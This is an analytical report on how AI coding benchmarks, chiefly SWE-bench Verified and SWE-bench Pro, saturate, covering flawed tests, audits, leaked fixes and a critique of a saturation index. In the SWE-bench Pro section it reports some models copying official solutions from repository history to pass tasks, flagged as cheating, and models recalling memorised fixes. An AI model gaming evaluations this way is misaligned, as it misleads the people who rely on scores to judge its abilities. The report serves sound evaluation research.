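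Researchers could measure how useful the models are to scientists with controlled trials, in which randomly chosen laboratories use a model on real projects. Months later, reviewers who don't know which laboratories used one would compare the results. Epoch AI suggests judging AI systems as professions already judge their members' work, for example by seeing whether a system can win a best-paper award at a conference. Unsolved problems could also serve as tests, since they have no answer key to leak. If models that score 95% on GPQA made no difference in the controlled trials, the sceptics would be right that the benchmark covers a narrow part of science, even though the models had learned to answer its questions.

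## SWE-bench Verified: real bugs, leaked fixes and human review

SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the four tests to paid work, because the model has to repair real software instead of choosing or calculating an answer. But human programmers had already solved all 500 of its tasks in public before the benchmark existed.

### One task from start to finish

OpenAI gives a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good one. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The bug report includes a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, along with the error message, which points to a variable called `kern` that the function uses before giving it a value.

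The model receives this report and SymPy's code repository as it stood before the repair, but is not told which file contains the fault. It repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. A sensible approach would be to search for `kernS`, run the user's example to reproduce the crash, find out when `kern` fails to get a value, and change that part of the code. The result is a "patch", a list of lines to delete and add.

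A program then applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. The test that SymPy's programmers added with their own fix checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns 2*x/(x-1). SymPy's existing tests must still pass.

The new test is fair because it checks only the behaviour the user reported. Any patch that fixes the crash will pass, however it is written.

### How 1,699 tasks became 500

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were less fair than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 of the original 2,294 tasks, chosen at random. Three developers separately rated each task on how unclear the bug report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unsuitable. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings, so one rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task.

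The reviewers objected to the bug report in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Many tasks had both faults, and a few had others. In total, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

A review like this could raise scores simply by removing difficult tasks. To check, OpenAI compared scores before and after the review within groups of tasks that the reviewers expected to take about the same time. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the quicker tasks. This suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just difficult ones.

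The screening missed many flawed tasks, even though OpenAI thought it had probably been too strict. The reviewers had time to study each project's code but weren't necessarily experts in it. It is also hard to notice that a test rejects correct solutions until someone writes a correct solution that fails.

### What the tasks demand

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) analysed the finished set for Epoch AI and found that about 90% of the tasks are fixes that would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

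| Estimated time for an engineer who knows the code | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the original repair |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | Not given |

The time estimates may be too low. In a small trial that Brand and Denain cite, engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks from the group estimated to be quickest, though the engineers may not have known the code well.

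The tasks also come from a narrow range of software. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from five of the twelve projects. Half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. According to one analysis that Brand and Denain cite, 87% of the tasks fix bugs, 9% add features and 4% reorganise existing code.

In June 2025, before scores neared 100%, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium problems in Python repositories on their own. They thought it would be little evidence that models can design a system or work in a company's private code, which they haven't seen in training. This is a limited version of the view that saturation shows progress, and it is easier to test than a claim about programming in general.

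Scores also depend heavily on the model's scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% normally and 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a version of its R1 model that scored 33% in Epoch AI's set-up. Some models often failed because they couldn't use the editing tools that Epoch AI gave them.

In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its set-up for running the benchmark. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that new scaffolding, better environments and higher limits on text length raised scores significantly. The models were the same, so this part of the rise was not progress in AI, and the earlier scores had understated what the models could do.

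The new set-up prevents one form of cheating, in which a model looks up the answer during the test. A repository normally includes a record of every change programmers have made, and if that record runs past the date of the bug report, it contains the human repair. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off internet access. This doesn't stop a model from using answers it saw in training.

### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

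The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress, OpenAI had its o3 model attempt the benchmark 64 times and picked out 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

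The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. One task concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmers added a function named `get_annotation` to do this. The hidden tests load that function by name, but the bug report never mentions it, so a model can add the type hints correctly and still fail.

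In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. One involves `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters. The bug report says the function misses the solution zero in certain cases. But the programmers had fixed two other problems in the same change, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

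Altogether, about 82 of the 138 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the full benchmark. A solver that wrote correct code for every task but had no inside knowledge might therefore score about 84%.

That ceiling is approximate. A solver could pass some flawed tests by making the same choices as the original programmers. The test that loads `get_annotation` also loads `get_visibility` from the same file, so a model that copied the project's naming style might choose the right name. On the other hand, OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may also have flawed tests that o3 passed from memory.

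Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of all tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the public leaderboard could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and allowing for faults in tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised it to 10%. OpenAI used more reviewers and a larger sample, and found more faults. Together, the two studies imply a ceiling between 84% and 95%.

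### Leaked fixes

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, original repair and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from memory. Another model rated how much the answers revealed, and the strongest cases were also checked to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

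All three models reproduced the original fixes or details of the task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled four lines of code that programmers had removed from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of a Django task, described the fault in how Django checks usernames and gave the exact fix, including the line numbers, which is even harder to explain without memorisation.

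These examples prove that some tasks leaked, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 did. A model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may also be able to solve the task without recalling it.

The evidence that leaks affected scores comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the Django bug report doesn't specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes.

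A programmer who knew recent versions of Django could have used the same knowledge, so the model needn't have memorised the benchmark itself. Its familiarity with Django would help in real work on Django but much less in private code, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder replacement.

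### How many points leakage can explain

The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, so inside knowledge of them can explain at most about six points of GPT-5.2's score. Leaks may have added more points on tasks with fair tests, but only on those the model couldn't have solved without them.

Later models scored well above 84%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than two months after OpenAI published its audit. A comparison by R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September, at 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%.

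If OpenAI's count of flawed tasks is right, a model that solved all 418 of the other tasks and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. Any model that scores higher must have passed some flawed tasks, and the last column of the table shows the minimum for each model.

| Date | Model | Score | Flawed tasks passed, at least | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 0 | OpenAI |
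| February 2026 | Best score at the time of the audit | 80.9% | 0 | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | About 52 of 82 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | About 60 of 82 | R&D World |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 67 of 82 | Vals AI |

Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least four-fifths of the tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the fixes, known how the software later developed, or guessed the original programmers' choices. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call a task impossible. A list of the flawed tasks each model passed, with the model's working, would help separate these explanations.

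Most of the long-term rise came from tasks that OpenAI hadn't found to be flawed. The score rose by about 64 points between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5, with at least 47 points coming from those tasks and at most 16 from the flawed ones. Leaked fixes could have helped on those tasks too, but they probably don't explain most of the gain, because the fixes were already public when OpenAI trained GPT-4o and the model still failed two-thirds of the benchmark.

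The most recent part of the rise is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 passed between 67 and 82 of the 82 flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 31 near-impossible tasks, which may all be among those 82. If the model that scored 80.9% passed 31 flawed tasks too, between 7 and 10 of the last 16 points would have come from tasks where correct code alone shouldn't normally be enough to pass, and the other 6 to 9 from ordinary tasks.

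Anthropic tested more directly whether memorisation explained Claude Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%. A Claude model compared each patch with the original human one and estimated the probability that the model that wrote it had memorised the original. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or a copied comment. Anthropic also checked separately for comments that closely matched the original ones. If any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, Anthropic removed that task for all of them.

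At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, including Verified. Claude Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least about 9.6 points of its 13.1-point lead on Verified remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, but it found signs that the model had memorised some harder tasks. When Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the model's score stayed about the same, while the older models' scores fell.

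The filter can detect copied code, but it would miss a model that had memorized only a function's name and wrote the rest itself. On a task like the one with `get_annotation`, the name might be enough. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it tried every level of strictness and the lead remained large at each. The result makes it unlikely that copied repairs produced most of the improvement, but it doesn't rule out help from smaller memorized details, such as function names.

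A better check would use new problems, as GSM1k did for arithmetic. Researchers could collect bugs reported in the same twelve projects after a model's training data ended, screen them in the same way and compare scores. SWE-bench Multimodal, which introduced a related benchmark with images, found that a model did better on bug reports from after its training data ended. Leakage would produce the opposite result, but Brand and Denain point out that the sample was small and the newer tasks may have been easier.

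Uncertainty about the highest achievable score also affects attempts to extrapolate from the scores. A LessWrong commenter on the post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* used a method to convert a score into a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. By this method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the time horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because scores had seemed certain to level off well below 100%, and the converted figures could mean almost anything unless that limit was known.

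### Why the AI Index put scores near 100%

The *AI Index Report 2026* gives a figure of "close to 100%" for 2025, which is a percentage of human performance, not of tasks solved. Stanford HAI says in the same passage that models were still below the human baseline. The best scores at the time were about 77% to 81%, depending on the set-up, so "close to 100%" would make sense if the human baseline was slightly above 80% of the tasks. OpenAI had also expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than all of the tasks.

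Scores have since come close to 100%. Stanford HAI lists a top score of 76.8% from February 2026, and Vals AI lists 97.0% from September. Both scores come from versions of a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, so differences in scaffold are unlikely to explain most of the 20-point gap.

### Would the programmers accept the patches?

A patch that passes every test can still be unsuitable for a real project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, studied this in March 2026. It asked four active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one on pytest, a testing tool.

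The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. METR took them from runs that Epoch AI had made before improving its set-up. For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to accept it or ask for changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the patch.

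Maintainers can disagree with each other, and a project's standards can change, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a corrected score of 50%.

After this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. A model that passed the tests on 60% of the tasks would typically have a corrected acceptance rate of about 36%. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the correction, the average gap was 34.9 points.

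Maintainers rejected some patches over style, such as long-winded code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious reasons, because the patch didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The corrected scores hardly changed, so minor objections to nearly finished patches can't explain the gap.

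The reasons for rejection also show progress that the automatic score didn't reflect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as these two models but wrote noticeably worse code.

METR also found what it calls weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than the automatic score. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so it could be chance. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

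The size of the average gap is better established, although the gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Because only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, it is unclear whether the models did worse on that project or the maintainer was stricter. METR's standard error accounts for chance in the selection of patches but not of maintainers, and four other maintainers might have given a different average.

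METR does not claim the gap shows that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their code. The maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also studied only one benchmark with one set-up, and says that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warns against taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems. The gap also makes METR's earlier finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers in early 2025 slightly less surprising.

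### Correct work rejected, inadequate work accepted

OpenAI found that the tests reject correct work, while METR found that they accept work that isn't good enough. The first error lowers a model's score and the second raises it, and both can occur in the same benchmark.

| | OpenAI's audit | METR's merge study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently | 296 patches for 95 tasks from three projects |
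| Reviewers | At least six engineers for each task | One of four maintainers for each patch |
| Question | Are the description and tests fair? | Would the project accept this patch? |
| Result | 59.4% of the tasks flawed | Acceptance 24 points below the automatic score |

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks. They found only one task, or 3.7%, where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to contradict OpenAI's 59.4%.

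Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations chose their tasks. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16% of the tasks in the whole benchmark are flawed. METR's 27 tasks included failures by weaker models, which more often fail because their code is wrong. These tasks came from a pilot study and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. None of them came from Pylint, SymPy or Django, the projects behind OpenAI's published examples of flawed tasks.

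The two organisations also used different standards. OpenAI counted a task as flawed if its tests could reject working code, whether or not any model had written such code. METR counted a task only if a maintainer would have accepted a particular patch that had failed. In METR's study, the models failed an average of about 44% of the tasks. If 16% of the tasks were flawed and the models failed all of those, flawed tasks would account for about ten of the 27. Before any correction, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the patches that passed the tests. At the same rate, they would have accepted failed patches on three to five of those ten tasks. They accepted only one, but chance could easily produce such a low number in so small a sample.

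As scores rise, wrongly accepted patches become a bigger concern than wrongly rejected ones. In 2025, the best models failed a quarter of the tasks, so unfair tests could make them look much less capable than they were. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so unfair tests can lower its score by at most three points. But a maintainer could still reject any number of the 485 patches that passed.

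## SWE-bench Pro: a harder replacement and its audit

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, which also created GSM1k, had released this harder test five months earlier. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026.

### What Scale AI changed

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the older test's format but uses much larger tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Every task in SWE-bench Pro requires changing at least ten, and the average official solution changes 107 lines across four files. In one task, the model has to extend Open Library, an online book catalogue, to look up missing details on Google Books when Amazon has none.

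The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, with at most 100 from each, so no project dominates as Django does in SWE-bench Verified. Besides Python, they cover Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

Scale AI tried to prevent contamination by dividing the tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open projects. Scale AI keeps these tasks private so that it can check for overfitting.
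- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups. Scale AI publishes scores on it but not the tasks.

The open projects all have "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to exclude such code from their training data for legal reasons. The licences are only a deterrent, because the code is as easy to download as any other public code.

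Scale AI also had people rewrite the task descriptions, list detailed requirements, and name any functions that the hidden tests call. This should prevent faults like the one in SWE-bench Verified's Pyreverse task. Without the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests rejecting valid solutions, but the extra text may also have helped the model by telling it what to build.

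### Why the first scores were so low

When SWE-bench Pro launched, the best models scored about 23% on its public set, while most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, attributes the lower scores to the new test being harder and more realistic. Morph, which sells services for coding agents, instead treats the gap between a model's two scores as a measure of how much SWE-bench Verified overstates the model's ability. Morph cites Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 80.6% on the old test and 54.2% on the new one.

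The fall in scores can't show which interpretation is right. A model that had memorised many of the old fixes would do worse on unfamiliar code, but so would one that had solved every old task without memorising the fixes and couldn't yet manage a change across four files. GSM1k could reveal familiarity with the old problems because its makers matched the difficulty of those problems. Scale AI deliberately made SWE-bench Pro harder, so scores would have fallen even if none of the old fixes had leaked into training data.

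A third cause of the fall was Scale AI's limit of 50 turns and $2 per attempt, which the company later acknowledged had held the models back. With 250 turns and no cost limit, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, and GPT-5's, at its high-effort setting, from 25.9% to 41.8%.

The gap between scores on the two tests has since narrowed. R&D World lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a gap of 19 points, compared with 15 points for Claude Mythos 5. If memorised Verified fixes were the main cause of the gap, Mythos 5 should have an especially large one, because it must have passed about 60 of the Verified tasks that OpenAI considered flawed. Improvement on long tasks in newer models would better explain the narrowing, although leaked solutions to SWE-bench Pro would have the same effect.

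### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These scores come from different set-ups. The 80.3% matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score at medium effort, with Scale AI's limits on turns and cost. Without those limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 43.6% in autumn 2025. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

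The set-up still affects the scores of newer models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tested several itself. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scores 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Switching to Codex added almost 15 points to the score of the small model GPT-5.4 nano.

### What OpenAI's audit found

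OpenAI first used an automatic filter to examine the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flag suspicious public tasks. It flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the public set.

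OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Two were already common in SWE-bench Verified: tests that are too strict, and instructions that leave out something the tests require. The audit also found two others:

- **Tests that are too lenient** barely check the requested feature, so unfinished work can pass.
- **Misleading instructions** point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

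The agents and engineers didn't always agree about the kind of fault. They differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the public set, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The true number of lenient tests may be higher still. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Lenient tests produce passes, which attract less attention than the suspicious failures produced by strict tests. An independent reviewer had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and posted the results online the day after OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro. Leniency was the most common fault, and the reviewer urged people not to switch to the benchmark.

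### Passes on broken tasks

Claude Mythos 5's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 public tasks. Each review left fewer tasks than that unflagged, so some of the passes must have been on tasks it flagged as broken.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes on broken tasks, at least | 56 | 105 |
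| Broken tasks with lenient tests as the main fault | About 30 | About 69 |
| Passes that leniency can't explain, at least | About 26 | About 36 |

These minimums assume that the model passed every unflagged task, which is unlikely. If it passed 90% of those tasks, it would have passed about 109 of the 200 broken tasks on the first count, or 153 of the 249 on the second.

As with SWE-bench Verified, a model can sometimes solve a broken task. It may guess the names a strict test expects, or ignore a misleading instruction because the surrounding code contradicts it. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

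A solver that wrote correct code but never guessed such details would pass the unflagged tasks and those with lenient tests, scoring about 77% by the agent-assisted count and 75% by the engineers' count. The company Datacurve audited the benchmark separately and, according to Morph, found that the automatic marking rejected 24% of correct solutions, which would put the ceiling at 76%. Datacurve had just released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, but its audit result is close to OpenAI's.

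Scores have risen further above this ceiling. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at 89.9%. If Anthropic used the original 731 tasks, the model passed about 657 of them. That would include at least 126 broken tasks if 200 are broken, or at least 175 if 249 are.

### Copied and remembered answers

Some models copied the official solution from the project's history, a loophole that Epoch AI closes in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve marked such passes as cheating. According to Morph, Datacurve found such passes by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, and none by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because of this copying.

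Copying may have had less effect on the scores than these figures suggest. CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to the website that hosts the code, though it warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. With these restrictions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a model that depended heavily on copied answers should have done much worse. Opus 4.6 may have copied many solutions that it could have written itself.

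Models could also remember solutions from training, despite the copyleft licences. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, quotes Anthropic as saying that its checks flagged signs of memorisation on some problems in its SWE-bench tests, but that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when those problems were excluded. The post objects that Anthropic still published the score for the full set, 64.3%, and didn't say which problems it had flagged.

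### Scores on private code

The commercial set is a better check because the start-ups' code isn't on the public internet. The table includes only models that Scale AI appears to have run with similar set-ups on both sets. Deng and colleagues published the 2025 scores, and Morph copied the 2026 scores from Scale AI's leaderboards.

| Model | Year of test | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points |
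|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Every model does worse on the private code, but the start-ups' tasks may also be harder, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business software, while Scale Labs describes the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Familiarity with public code added roughly 5 to 16 points to the three 2026 scores if the two sets are equally hard, and less if the private tasks are harder.

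Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller gap than GPT-5.4, although Datacurve had caught only the Claude model copying answers. The smaller gap is further evidence that copying didn't greatly inflate Claude's public score, unless the private environments had the same loophole. But with only 276 private tasks, chance could explain most of the difference between the two gaps.

The best commercial score rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year, and leaked public fixes can't explain that. The limits on turns and cost can explain some of it, because they applied only to the earlier score. Lifting them multiplied GPT-5's public score by 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.4. A similar increase would have raised Claude Opus 4.1's commercial score from 17.8% to between 29% and 43%, leaving a rise of 8 to 23 points. Models therefore probably improved on code they hadn't seen, but by much less than the 57-point rise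 on the public set suggests. This check doesn't cover the latest public gains, because the models with public scores of 80% or more aren't on Scale AI's commercial leaderboard.

### A new test restarts the dispute

OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release and SWE-bench Pro after only ten. Both benchmarks have the same kinds of fault because their makers built them from changes that programmers had already made to real projects. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests for such projects to check one particular change, and these tests often reject other valid solutions. Scale AI's longer tasks and added requirements didn't solve this problem. OpenAI didn't name another replacement but asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

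Scale AI has tried to repair the benchmark with a second version. According to Morph, it came out in September 2026 with 642 public tasks and a set-up that keeps models offline. If these tasks come from the original 731, Scale AI removed 89, so at least 111 of the 200 that OpenAI judged broken in its agent-assisted review remain, possibly in corrected form. Scale AI reports that the official solutions pass all 642. This rules out tasks that nobody could pass, but a task's tests could still reject other correct solutions or accept incomplete ones.

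When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists another test, FrontierCode, in place of DeepSWE.

Each replacement separates the leading models again for a while, but it also has new tasks, a new set-up and new faults, so a change in scores has several possible causes. Scale AI could remove most of these differences by running the latest models on its held-out set. It took those 858 tasks from the same kind of open projects as the public ones and prepared them in the same way, so the two sets should be about equally hard. If the models scored much lower on the held-out set, that would be good evidence that they were familiar with the public tasks, although a small drop wouldn't rule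 out memorised code, because the held-out projects are public too. Scale Labs says it won't publish results for this set on its public leaderboards.

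## Comparing sixty benchmarks: what predicts saturation

Auditing a single benchmark can expose its faults, but finding out which kinds of test saturate soonest requires comparing many. Akhtar and colleagues looked for patterns across sixty benchmarks. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, for example, tests with secret questions should take longer to saturate than public ones.

Akhtar and colleagues started with 61 documents in which large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, reported their models' results between January 2022 and November 2025. The documents mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five documents and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard. They then added tests from highly cited papers and from searches for scarce types, such as multilingual tests. The final sixty include MMLU, GSM8K,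 GPQA and SWE-bench. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. The sample favours well-known tests, so its saturation rate may not apply to benchmarks in general.

### The saturation index

The index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's score, *s*₅, on a test with *n* items:

- Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]
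- Size of the gap in standard errors: R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE
- Saturation index: exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" from 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below 0.01.

The usual formula for the standard error divides by *n*, but this one divides by √*n*, which treats a test with 500 items as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this "effective" size to stop the number of items from dominating the index. It makes a large difference. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 93%:

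| | Effective size (√500) | Full size (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| Saturation index | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

The study's headline result is that 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) have high or very high saturation, with 15 in the "high" band and 14 in the "very high" band. Using each test's full size, *n*, would raise its index to the power of √*n*. An index in the "high" band, which runs from 0.7 to 0.9, would then stay above 0.7 only if the test had 11 items or fewer. Even AIME 2025, a small set of competition mathematics problems, has 30. All 15 benchmarks in the "high" band would therefore fall below 0.7, leaving at most 14 of the 29 with high or very high saturation.

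That doesn't make the lower count correct. In the example, the gap is 1.33 standard errors at full size, but statisticians usually require 1.96 before they call two scores different. The full-size index therefore labels a test "low" even though it can't reliably separate the first model from the fifth. The table shows both versions of the index for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail.

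| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Full-size index | Gap in standard errors, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 | 8.7 |

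By the usual standard, the scores of the first and fifth models are too close to separate on MATH-500 and LiveBench, but not on the other three benchmarks. Under the published index, LiveCodeBench is also saturated. For tests with more than about 116 items, the index always has a looser threshold for saturation than the usual standard, so the true number of saturated benchmarks is probably below 29. How far below depends on the scores and sizes of all sixty benchmarks.

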